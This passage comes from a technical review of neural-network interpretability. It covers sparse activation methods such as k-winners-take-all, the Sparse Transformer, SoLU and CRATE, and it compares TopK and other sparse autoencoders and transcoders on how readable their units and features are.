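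The limit also makes a model of a given width worse at predicting text, and a worse model might have learned only simple features that are easy to label. To rule this out, Korznikov and colleagues compared models with the same loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The dense model with 1,024 units per layer predicts about as well as the sparse one, yet its units score only 0.605.

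The reported gain over this model is 43 percent, which understates the difference because guessing already scores 0.5. The sparse units score 0.366 above chance, about 3.5 times the dense units' margin of 0.105.

Some of the gain probably comes from cutting off weak activations. A dense unit may respond strongly to one feature and weakly to many others. TopK would set such a unit to zero whenever eight others were more active. Ignoring a dense unit's weak activations during inspection might also make its label fit better, but the network would still use them. In the Sparse Transformer, a unit outside the top eight has no effect on the output, so an observer can ignore it without leaving out anything the network uses.

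Korznikov and colleagues also labelled 20 random units by hand, four from each layer, and found a recognizable concept for each. One unit responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to the lesson at the end of a story and a third to loud noises. The labels fit the strongest activations best. For example, one unit responds most strongly to the colon or dash that comes before a surprise, such as a rainbow or a dead bird. It also responds, at about a tenth of its peak activation, to words like "that" and "it" with no colon or dash nearby.

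These 20 units also differ widely in selectivity. The surprise unit fires about 60 times as often as one that responds to the phrase "made sure".

The Sparse Transformer has no Hebbian term, so error-driven learning can be enough to produce readable units under competition, at least with this much text. In O'Reilly's experiments, a network with k-winners-take-all and only error-driven learning got 99 percent of new patterns wrong, but it had feedback connections, which the Sparse Transformer lacks, and far less data, with only 100 training patterns.

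### Circuits of about a dozen units

A readable unit is more useful if the network relies on a few such units at a time. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits, small groups of units that together produce a particular prediction. They ranked units by how much each affected the probability of the predicted word, and added units to the circuit one by one. Two measurements describe the result:

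- Faithfulness is the word's probability when every unit outside the circuit is set to zero, divided by its normal probability. It should be close to 1.
- Completeness is the word's probability when the circuit itself is set to zero, divided by its normal probability. It should be close to 0.

For the prompt about the hungry boy, the model gives the word "eat" a probability of 98 percent. A circuit of 11 units has a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20. Setting 11 random units to zero instead of the circuit's units hardly changes the probability. The circuit can be read in order. Units in the first layer respond to "for", "something" and "to", others represent hunger and a named character, and units in the later layers raise the probability of "eat".

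The team repeated the search for 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 units or fewer were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median was 12. Many of these circuits are incomplete, though. Three units are enough to predict "mirror" after a sentence about a girl brushing her hair, but without them the model still assigns the word 90 percent of its normal probability. Other units evidently support the same prediction, so reading only those three would give a correct but partial explanation.

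Korznikov and colleagues didn't run the same search on their dense models, and small circuits alone don't show that k-winners-take-all helped. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits traced through language models' feedforward units are as sparse as those traced through the latents of sparse autoencoders. The stronger evidence for the Sparse Transformer is that people can label the units in its circuits.

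### What the limit costs

Across the 35 models, the loss follows a simple formula fairly closely:

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the width of the layer in multiples of 256 units. Going from 64 winners to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent. Doubling the width lowers it by about 2.6 percent. To keep the loss the same with an eighth of the winners, the width must therefore grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3.

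That penalty applies to moving from one sparse model to a sparser one. The penalty for moving from no limit to eight winners is larger, since the sparse model needed 8,192 units per layer to match a dense model with 1,024. Most of those units are inactive for any given token, but the layer still has to compute a value for every unit to find the top eight.

Very wide and very sparse layers also leave more units nearly unused. Korznikov and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it was active for fewer than one token in a million. In their main model, 3.5 percent of units were dead. When they doubled the number of units but kept eight winners, 22.9 percent were dead, even though the program kept restarting inactive units during training. They therefore chose the narrower model for their tests.

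The experiment also started all the models from the same random seed, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. The team scored only one level of sparsity, so it is unclear whether 64 winners would give most of the benefit of eight. TinyStories uses simple language, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that a model this small can't learn features for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. Such features might be harder to label, and there could be many more of them per unit.

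### Competition only during training

An earlier experiment on TinyStories also used k-winners-take-all but seems to point the other way. The paper, *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "More Interpretability, Less Sparsity".

Ferrao and colleagues added learned gates to a model with about three million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The gates score the units and attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention layer, and only the k highest-scoring ones stay active. Training runs both the full network and this reduced version, and lowers the sum of their prediction errors. Keeping or silencing a component is an abrupt change, with no gradual slope for training to follow, so they replace it with a smooth function when calculating the weight changes. This function is centred halfway between the kth and (k+1)th scores.

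After training, the gates are switched off. The finished model is an ordinary dense transformer that learned under competition but runs without it.

Ferrao and colleagues ran a simulation test on only one of their eight gated models, and its units were somewhat more readable than those of a model trained without gates. The average correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the ungated model. They also searched all eight gated models for the circuit that identifies who receives an object in sentences about giving. This circuit had 79 connections in the ungated model and between 30 and 70 in the gated ones. A smaller k did not reliably give a smaller circuit. In one of the two designs, the circuit had 30 connections with k = 4 and 54 with k = 2.

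The "less sparsity" in the subtitle refers to the L1 norm, a sum of absolute values, which rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. Ferrao and colleagues describe it variously as a norm of the activations and a norm of the weights. Neither counts active units. A layer with two activations of 3 has a higher L1 norm than one with ten activations of 0.5, though far fewer of its units are active. A norm of the weights doesn't directly measure activity at all. The gates are also off when the finished model runs, so nothing limits its activity.

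The two results are therefore compatible. The Sparse Transformer's units are readable while the limit is applied, and a little of the benefit seems to remain in the self-ablating models after it is removed. The second finding is much weaker, because the gated models had 13 to 22 percent worse perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, and Ferrao and colleagues had no dense model of equal performance to compare them with.

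### Softer competition and hidden features

The first attempt to build readable units into large transformers used competition without a fixed number of winners. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The fraction is the exponential of the unit's excitation divided by the sum of the exponentials for all units in the layer, so strongly excited units suppress weakly excited ones. Excitations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. A unit with an excitation of 4 keeps nearly all of it if the other three are at 0. If the same total is spread evenly, each of the four units falls from 1 to 0.25. The function therefore encourages a network to represent a feature with one unit instead of many.

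SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. After the team added layer normalization, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, SoLU models performed like ordinary models within 5 percent of their own size.

Three of the researchers judged the readability of 60 units from each model without knowing which model a unit came from. For each unit, they read about 20 passages in which it was most active and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of the ordinary units passed, compared with about 60 percent of the SoLU units. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33 and 42 percent. With 60 units per model, that nine-point gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be due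 to chance.

Normalization complicates even the good results. In a 16-layer model, adding normalization without SoLU produced about half of the gain in readability. Normalization can also undo SoLU's suppression of features spread over many units. If all of a layer's activations become a hundred times smaller, normalization restores them to their former size, so the next layer can receive such a feature at full strength. The raters looked at the activations before this rescaling, when the feature is faint and easy to miss.

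Elhage and colleagues therefore warned that SoLU may make some features easier to read by hiding others in small activations. They later became more pessimistic about their rating method too, because it tests only whether a unit has one meaning when strongly active. Training could improve this score by making strong activations cleaner without making the units cleaner overall.

A strict k-winners rule avoids this problem because a losing unit outputs exactly zero, and later rescaling cannot recover what it would have contributed. The Sparse Transformer's score is also harder to inflate in this way, because its test includes some passages that activate the unit only weakly, although it favours those that activate it strongly.

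### Sparse coding inside the layers

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, limited activity with a penalty, much like Olshausen and Field's method for images. Each layer of their model, CRATE, looks for a few patterns that add up to the token's representation z. It starts with all activations A at zero and twice applies the update

A ← ReLU(A − ηDᵀ(DA − z) − ηλ),

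where the columns of D are the patterns, η is a step size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The difference DA − z is the part of z that the current activations get wrong. A unit becomes more active if its pattern fits what is still missing. Units with similar patterns inhibit each other, because once one of them has accounted for part of z, less is left for the others. The last term subtracts a small constant from every unit, which silences the weakest.

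Bai and Ma compared CRATE with versions of GPT-2 that had the same number of layers and units. They used simulation tests, so the scores are correlations and chance is 0:

| Layers | CRATE, random passages | GPT-2, random passages | CRATE, top and random passages | GPT-2, top and random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0.081 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 0.014 | 0.091 | 0.036 |
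| 6 | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| 12 | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.068 | 0.063 |

The headline gain of 103 percent comes from the six-layer models on random passages, where the correlation rose from 0.031 to 0.064. A label with a correlation of 0.064 barely predicts when a unit will fire. Bai and Ma used fairly small language models to write and test the labels, which may have lowered all the scores. With one layer, CRATE did worse than GPT-2, and with 12 layers its advantage almost disappeared when the test included top passages.

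CRATE also predicts text less well than GPT-2. With three layers, its loss was 3.46, compared with 3.11 for GPT-2. Bai and Ma argue that poorer performance doesn't explain the higher scores, since CRATE's units became more readable as training continued and its loss fell. But they didn't compare CRATE with a GPT-2 model of equal loss.

It is also doubtful that CRATE tests sparse activity, because Bai and Ma found that its activations were denser than GPT-2's. They explain that the two are not quite comparable, because CRATE's activations encode a layer's entire output, while GPT-2's units only add to a representation that is itself dense. Even so, fewer active units can't explain why CRATE scored higher. The competition between similar patterns might, but they did not test it separately.

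### Sparse weights instead of sparse activity

Another way to simplify a network is to remove connections. According to Korznikov and colleagues, Leo Gao and colleagues did this in November 2025 by training transformers with sparse weights to get compact circuits that people can inspect.

Sparse activity and sparse weights make units easier to understand in different ways. A unit in the Sparse Transformer is inactive for nearly all tokens, so a person can look through the few cases in which it fires. But it can still have 256 incoming and 256 outgoing nonzero weights, and its meaning may not be obvious from those weights alone. With sparse weights, a unit has only a few connections, so a person can trace what activates it and what it affects. Such a unit might be easy to understand even if it is active for half of all tokens. For example, if a unit's only incoming connection is from a unit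 that detects capital letters, a person can understand what activates it without reading a list of passages.

A network can combine sparse weights with the sparse activations that k-winners-take-all produces. In Ahmad and Scheinkman's network for recognizing spoken words, the hidden layer kept 10 percent of its units active and had 40 percent of its possible connections. But either kind of sparsity can exist without the other, so evidence that one makes circuits easier to trace doesn't show that the other does.

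### Larger models with few active units

Many of the largest language models already use a form of k-winners-take-all. A mixture-of-experts model divides each feedforward layer into blocks of units, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. Developers use this design to add many more parameters without much more computation per token. But the router picks whole experts, so the units inside a chosen expert can be as densely active as those in any other model.

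Evidence is mixed on whether this makes single units readable. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues to support the view that the active units remain polysemantic. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) cites a study by Herbst and colleagues that found units became less polysemantic as routing became sparser. Both can be right, because units can become less polysemantic and still have several meanings each.

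Schug took the design to its limit by shrinking each expert to a single unit and choosing eight at a time. His largest models use less than 0.1 percent of their feedforward parameters for each token. To avoid calculating every unit's excitation, his gating network computes two short lists of scores. Each unit corresponds to a pair of scores, one from each list, so two lists of 1,000 scores are enough to choose among a million units.

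In models with up to four billion parameters, this extremely sparse layer matched or beat dense layers and ordinary mixtures of experts that used the same amount of computation. Schug notes that equal computation doesn't mean equal training time, because current chips work best with dense calculations.

His units differ from those of the Sparse Transformer. The gating network selects a unit using separate weights, and the unit itself computes a plain weighted sum, which can be positive or negative. The unit's own input weights therefore affect what it contributes once selected, but not whether it is selected. Adding a nonlinear function to the units, as most networks do, made predictions worse.

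Schug studied readability only in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, and he looked at the whole set of eight chosen units instead of labelling each unit. For a given token, he searched for other tokens that activated a similar set. The sets for "dog" resembled those for "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse", and the sets for one character's name resembled those for other names. For "wore", even the closest matches had no apparent connection. He also replaced the gating weights for prompts such as "The turtle was" with those from a prompt about something else. This moved the prediction part of the way towards the other prompt's adjective, so the sets do affect what the model predicts.

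These results show that similar tokens activate similar combinations of units, which can also be true of a dense code. They don't show whether any one of the eight units has a meaning of its own. Schug's larger models would be good for testing this, because they have the sparse activity of the Sparse Transformer at a much larger scale.

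## How is sparsity imposed on a model after training, and can people read the result?

Most of the language models that people want to inspect were trained with no limit on how many units could be active. Retraining them under k-winners-take-all would be expensive and would produce different models, so researchers usually train a second, sparse network on the original model's activations instead.

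### Why not add the rule to the finished model?

The simplest method would be to switch on k-winners-take-all after training, but this can change how later layers respond, because they learned their weights while every unit could contribute, including the weakly active ones. Suppose a unit in the next layer becomes active when its input exceeds 5. Eight strongly active units contribute 0.4 each and 60 weakly active ones contribute 0.05 each, for a total of 6.2. If the rule keeps only the eight strongest, the total for the same text falls to 3.2 and the unit stays inactive.

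Trained models can tolerate having some of their activations set to zero. According to *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), activity in trained transformers is already somewhat sparse. In *Activation Sparsity Opportunities for Compressing General Large Language Models* (2024), researchers set small activations in three models to zero. Perplexity hardly changed with 30 percent of activations at zero, but it generally rose as the share increased to 50 percent. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), the larger Gemma 3 models tolerated more sparsity if they had been through instruction training. These levels of sparsity are all far below that of the Sparse Transformer, where 99.9 percent of a layer is at zero.

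Even a network trained with k-winners-take-all adapts to the k used in training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports running sparse autoencoders with a different k after training. A small increase in k improved the reconstruction, but a larger increase made it substantially worse.

### Choosing winners among the existing units

A researcher could also apply the rule only for reading, by recording the k most active units for each token and ignoring the rest. The model itself would run as before. Paulo and colleagues did this with two models and gave the units the same fuzzing and detection tests as the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These are the median scores:

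| What they tested | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 units | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 units | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents for a feedforward layer | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 units | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 units | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Random descriptions scored 0.51, so the Llama units were barely readable even with only the winners kept. Keeping 32 winners instead of 256 added at most 0.03 in either model, while the latents scored far higher than the units did. Picking winners among units that learned without competition therefore does little to make them readable, and most of the gain comes from learning a new set of directions. Dictionary size matters less, because the Gemma dictionary with 16,000 latents scored only 0.03 to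 0.04 below the one with 131,000.

The comparison has no row for units without any cut, so it doesn't show how much the first cut, to 256, had already helped.

### A TopK sparse autoencoder, step by step

The version of the sparse autoencoder closest to k-winners-take-all is the TopK autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey introduced for images. For a language model, it works as follows:

1. The model processes a large amount of text. For each token, a program records a list x of d numbers at one point in the model, often the residual stream, which is the running list that every layer reads and updates.
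2. The encoder subtracts a learned constant list b from x and multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc. This gives one score for each of n latents, where n is usually much larger than d.
3. The selection step keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, so the code is z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)).
4. The decoder has a fixed direction, a list of d numbers, for each latent. It multiplies the directions of the k winners by their activations, adds them up and adds b back. The result is the reconstruction x̂ = W_dec z + b.
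5. The loss is the squared error |x − x̂|². Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to lower it, and the language model's own weights never change.

This loss doesn't measure whether the learned features are meaningful. The hope is that if the model builds x from a few features at a time, learning the directions of those features will give the lowest error when rebuilding x from k directions. A small error isn't enough to show that this has happened. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out that an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible x, while revealing no structure.

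In practice, many latents stop winning during training. A latent that loses on every token has no effect on the reconstruction, so the loss doesn't change it, much like a silent unit in Leabra. The paper counts a latent as dead if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures up to 90 percent of the latents died. Two changes reduced this to 7 percent in the largest dictionary. W_enc starts as the transpose of W_dec, so each latent initially responds to the same direction that it adds to the output. An additional loss also trains the dead latents closest to winning to reconstruct the part of the input that the winners didn't.

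Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, used this design to study a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They recorded the residual stream at the 13th layer while the model solved math problems, and trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents. To keep training stable, they started with k = 200 and lowered it to 20 during the first half of the first pass through the data.

### Three features in a plane

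The smallest useful example has three features and a layer of two units. The features have directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit outputs 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two, so it responds to all three. An autoencoder with three latents can give each feature its own latent. Suppose its decoder has learned the three directions, its encoder uses the same directions, b is zero, and negative winners become zero.

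If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, x is (1, 0). The encoder multiplies x by each direction and gets scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With k = 1, the first latent wins and the decoder returns exactly (1, 0). Features 2 and 3 work the same way.

If features 1 and 2 are both present with a strength of 1, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. With k = 1, only one of the tied latents can stay active, and the squared error is 0.75, which is three quarters of the squared length of x. With k = 2, both correct latents stay active, and adding their directions with a strength of 1 each rebuilds x exactly.

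However, the encoder gives them only half strength, so the reconstruction is half of x, with a squared error of 0.25. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this, but feature 1 on its own would then get a strength of 2. No single set of encoder weights is right for both cases, so the trained weights are a compromise. A slower method could search for the best strengths for each input separately. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, deliberately avoided such methods because they might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot use.

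The example also shows that limiting the number of winners can remove ambiguity. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, so strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) give the same x. The code is therefore ambiguous when all three latents can be active, even though the dictionary is correct. If at most two can be active and none can be negative, every x has exactly one code.

### How this differs from Leabra's rule

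A TopK autoencoder and a Leabra layer both keep the most excited units, but they apply the rule in quite different circumstances:

| | Leabra's kWTA | TopK sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| When the limit applies | Whenever the network runs, during training and afterwards | Only in the second network, after the model has finished training |
| What the network computes with | The sparse code | Its original activations, which are usually dense |
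| How modellers choose k | From activity levels in the brain, typically 15 to 25 percent of a layer | From the trade-off between error and sparsity, for example 32 of 32,768 latents (0.1 percent) |
| How strict k is | Flexible in the average-based version | Exactly k for every token |
| What learning rewards | Correct answers, plus a small Hebbian term for frequent correlations | A small reconstruction error |

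The second row matters most for inspection. In Leabra, later layers receive only the sparse code, so a person who reads the active units sees what the network uses. In a language model with an autoencoder attached, the next layer receives x, and the latents are a proposed description of x.

The last row is the basis of an argument for adding sparsity after training. Bricken and colleagues first tried to limit activity during training, in some models to a single active unit, and found that units could still have several meanings. They explain this with an imaginary model that has one on-off unit and four equally common features, A to D. Only one feature is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the unit is active only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly but can only give the other three tokens equal probability when the unit is off. Its average loss is then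 (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit is active for both A and B, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours the unit with two meanings.

The average squared error is 0.5 for both arrangements when the task is to reconstruct a list with a 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others. Training an autoencoder on squared error therefore doesn't create the same pressure to combine features.

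Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture can't produce language models whose units all have a single meaning. The Sparse Transformer's scores don't contradict that, but they show that competition during training can still help a great deal. Bricken and colleagues' argument is weakest when the features a unit combines are related. For example, a unit for both "cat" and "dog" would have a good label.

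### Other ways to limit the latents

Earlier sparse autoencoders, including Bricken and colleagues', have no fixed k. They set negative scores to zero and add an L1 penalty to the loss, λ Σz, which is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ. The penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should be active. If one latent with a direction of length 1 represents a feature of strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and one of strength 0.1 or less gets an activation of 0.

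*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* checks for this shrinkage by keeping the same latents active and recalculating their activations to minimize the error. The activations rose on average in L1 autoencoders but showed no such bias in TopK autoencoders. In GPT-2 small, the TopK latents were also easier to describe with simple patterns of tokens. The patterns captured at least 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for L1 latents, with only slightly more false alarms.

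JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θ. A score above θ passes through unchanged, and any other score becomes zero:

J(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise.

This avoids shrinkage, and the number of active latents can vary from token to token. However, the switch at θ is abrupt, so training needs an approximate slope, as it did for the gates in the self-ablating models. (Gated autoencoders, another variant, use separate calculations to decide whether a latent is active and how active it is.)

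BatchTopK applies the limit to a group of inputs together, so k is an average per input, as in Leabra's average-based rule. In the stroke code for letters, BatchTopK with k = 3 would keep the six highest scores across L and E, which can be two for L and four for E. It estimates a threshold for use on single inputs after training. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK does, but that a comparison with JumpReLU in the model Gemma 2 2B had mixed results.

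Neither TopK nor BatchTopK directly limits how often a single latent is active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) discusses latents that are active on more than 10 or even 50 percent of tokens. Some represent a token's position in the text, which is relevant to every token.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder for a feedforward layer describes the layer's output but not how the layer produced it. A transcoder is a sparse network that receives the layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's output, so its latents can replace the layer's units. A TopK transcoder has the same form as a feedforward layer of the Sparse Transformer, but it learns to imitate a trained dense layer rather than to predict text.

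Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, also tested a "skip transcoder", which adds an ordinary linear map from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

They trained autoencoders and skip transcoders on the same layers with k = 32 and labelled about 500 latents from each. They also replaced the layer's output with each network's reconstruction and measured how much the language model's loss rose:

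| Model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Added loss, SAE | Added loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

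The skip transcoder did better on every measure, although its lead in readability was smallest in Gemma. Its linear map has no latents to read, so part of the layer's computation bypasses the readable code. This doesn't explain the higher readability scores, because a plain transcoder for Pythia 160M, which has no linear map, scored almost as high, with 85.4 percent on fuzzing and 78.7 percent on detection. The plain transcoder was less accurate, however, and raised the model's loss by 1.23 percent, more than the autoencoder did.

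### Can people read sparse word vectors?

In an early test with human readers, Subramanian and colleagues used word vectors they had made sparse after training. Their network, SPINE, gives each word 1,000 activations between 0 and 1. Although they call it "k-sparse", it uses two sparsity terms in the loss rather than selecting k winners. One term penalizes any unit whose average activation over all the words exceeds 0.15. A unit could satisfy this term by being slightly active for every word, so the other term adds z(1 − z) for each activation z, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1.

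The intruder test used the four words with the highest activations for each unit and covered 300 units from each sparse code. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. A random guess is correct 20 percent of the time.

| Starting vectors | Dense original | Earlier sparse code | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The dense units were close to unreadable, and SPINE made most of them readable. All three workers gave the same answer for 47 percent of the units SPINE produced from GloVe, compared with 22 percent of the original GloVe units.

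The code in the middle column, by Faruqui and colleagues, also has 1,000 units and an L1 penalty, yet it was much harder to read, so the two together don't guarantee a readable code. The comparison isn't quite even, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE on an automatic measure of whether a unit's top words belong together, while Faruqui and colleagues chose their settings for a word similarity task. On that task, SPINE did slightly worse than the dense vectors it started from, but it matched or beat them on most of the others. With 2,000 or more units, SPINE became even more readable, but its performance on the other tasks fell severely.

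Because the intruder questions use only each unit's top words, they don't test its weaker activations.

### How do latents compare with a model's own units?

Bricken and colleagues tested weak activations as well as strong ones. They trained an L1 autoencoder with 4,096 latents on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 feedforward units. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated latents and units without knowing which were which. For each one, he saw examples from different parts of its activation range and scored each part separately. The scores reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the tokens that the latent or unit made more likely.

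Jermyn scored 412 parts of the range from 162 latents and units. The median score for the units was 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis. The median for the latents was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is very large, but it depends on the judgement of one team member. The team also left out 460 latents that were dead or almost never active.

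Latents also scored higher than units in automated tests. The language model Claude wrote a description of each latent or unit, then used the description to judge whether that latent or unit promoted particular tokens. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for units, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) likewise reports higher automated scores for latents than for units or for the directions found by other decomposition methods.

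A few latents have labels that a program can check. One of them responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training text. When this latent was active, the token was in Arabic script 81 percent of the time, ranging from 25 percent for its weakest activations to 98 percent for its strongest. It missed some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", which activated a different latent. The closest match among the model's own units responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a tiny share. Bricken and colleagues chose this latent because it was easy to check, so it doesn't show how well a typical latent matches its label.

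Reading a latent can also require knowledge the reader lacks at first. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the dictionary with 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits, but the third had no obvious pattern until the team decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. A rater with two minutes per latent would probably have called the third one unreadable.

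### Harder tests of the labels

Most latents are active on very few tokens, which makes some tests too easy. Paulo and colleagues point out that randomly chosen passages where a latent is inactive are usually about something else. If a latent responds to "stop" only after "don't", the label "the word stop" will still sort most random passages correctly. This gives sparse latents an advantage over dense units, which are active in a much wider range of text. The comparison with the top 32 units is fairer because the cut makes those units rarely active too.

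*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a test in which three people read a description of a latent and chose which of two passages with similar meanings strongly activated it. With descriptions from the best method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 out of 50 latents, or 87 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The descriptions were therefore specific enough to tell similar texts apart. However, the test used strong activations and did not include the model's own units.

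Weak activations remain harder to read. In the intruder test by Paulo and Belrose, which used TopK latents with k = 32, people were right 78 percent of the time for the strongest activations, well above their overall average. To test whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates, the two researchers showed a language model four passages that activated a latent strongly and one that activated it weakly. The model identified the weak one 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. If each latent only marked one feature as present or absent, the model should have done no better than guessing. Some of these latents may represent features that vary by degree, and others may mix a clear main meaning with weaker, unrelated ones.

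That test had no comparison with ordinary units either. Some human studies are larger. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), twelve raters judged 342 latents without knowing their source, but the study compared two types of autoencoder, not latents with ordinary units. The claim that latents are more readable than the units they replace therefore depends mainly on Jermyn's ratings and automated scores.

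Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label on a scale much like the three tests of inspection. A label based on selected examples has weak support, and one that predicts activity on new text has moderate support. For stronger support, the label must distinguish the latent from similar ones. By that standard, many latents have labels with moderate support and some have better, so people can read a good part of what these methods produce. But all of this evidence is about whether a latent can be labelled, not whether the model computes with the feature the label names.

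## Are features found after training the ones the model uses?

It is hard to check whether a model uses the feature that a label names, because nobody has a list of an ordinary language model's true features. Researchers have therefore tested autoencoders on data and models whose features they know. They have also tested autoencoders with random parts, and autoencoders fitted to untrained models, to see how high the usual scores can get when there is little to discover.

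### Synthetic data with 3,200 known features

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on the artificial data that supplied the numbers for the earlier counting example, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 of them in each activation. The team trained four types of autoencoder with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so each had the right size and the right sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of some latent was above 0.8. (A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.)

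| Autoencoder | Recovered, equally frequent features | Recovered, varied frequencies | Variance explained, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 71% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 71% |

Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to learn features at several levels of detail. When the features were equally frequent, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance.

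TopK's near-perfect result is surprising because k was fixed, even though the number of features varied from input to input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit makes it harder to find other ways of reconstructing the data during training.

The second column of results is more relevant to language, where some features are far more common than others. In this data, the most common features could appear in about one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000, with frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent. Rare features therefore contribute very little to the error, and giving them latents would barely reduce it. All four types recovered mainly the most common features.

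All four dictionaries also explained the same share of the variance, even though TopK found about five times as many features as the others, so reconstruction error couldn't show which dictionary was most accurate.

The features in this test were independent, unlike those in real text. The team also tried a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. With 20 active latents, its average similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three.

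### The Sparse Transformer as an answer key

A similar test is possible on the Sparse Transformer, a model of English whose own units are mostly readable. Each feedforward layer outputs a weighted sum of its active units' output vectors, so these vectors are the correct answer for any method that tries to split the output into parts.

Korznikov and colleagues used the middle one of the model's five layers. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the layer's output and a transcoder to predict that output from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 latents and k = 8, the same as the layer itself. To measure recovery, they compared each true vector u with the most similar latent direction r and averaged over all N units:

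similarity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ).

The autoencoder scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709, which correspond to angles of about 62 and 45 degrees. A set of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score roughly 0.24. The autoencoder learned something about the true vectors, but its typical latent pointed in a clearly different direction.

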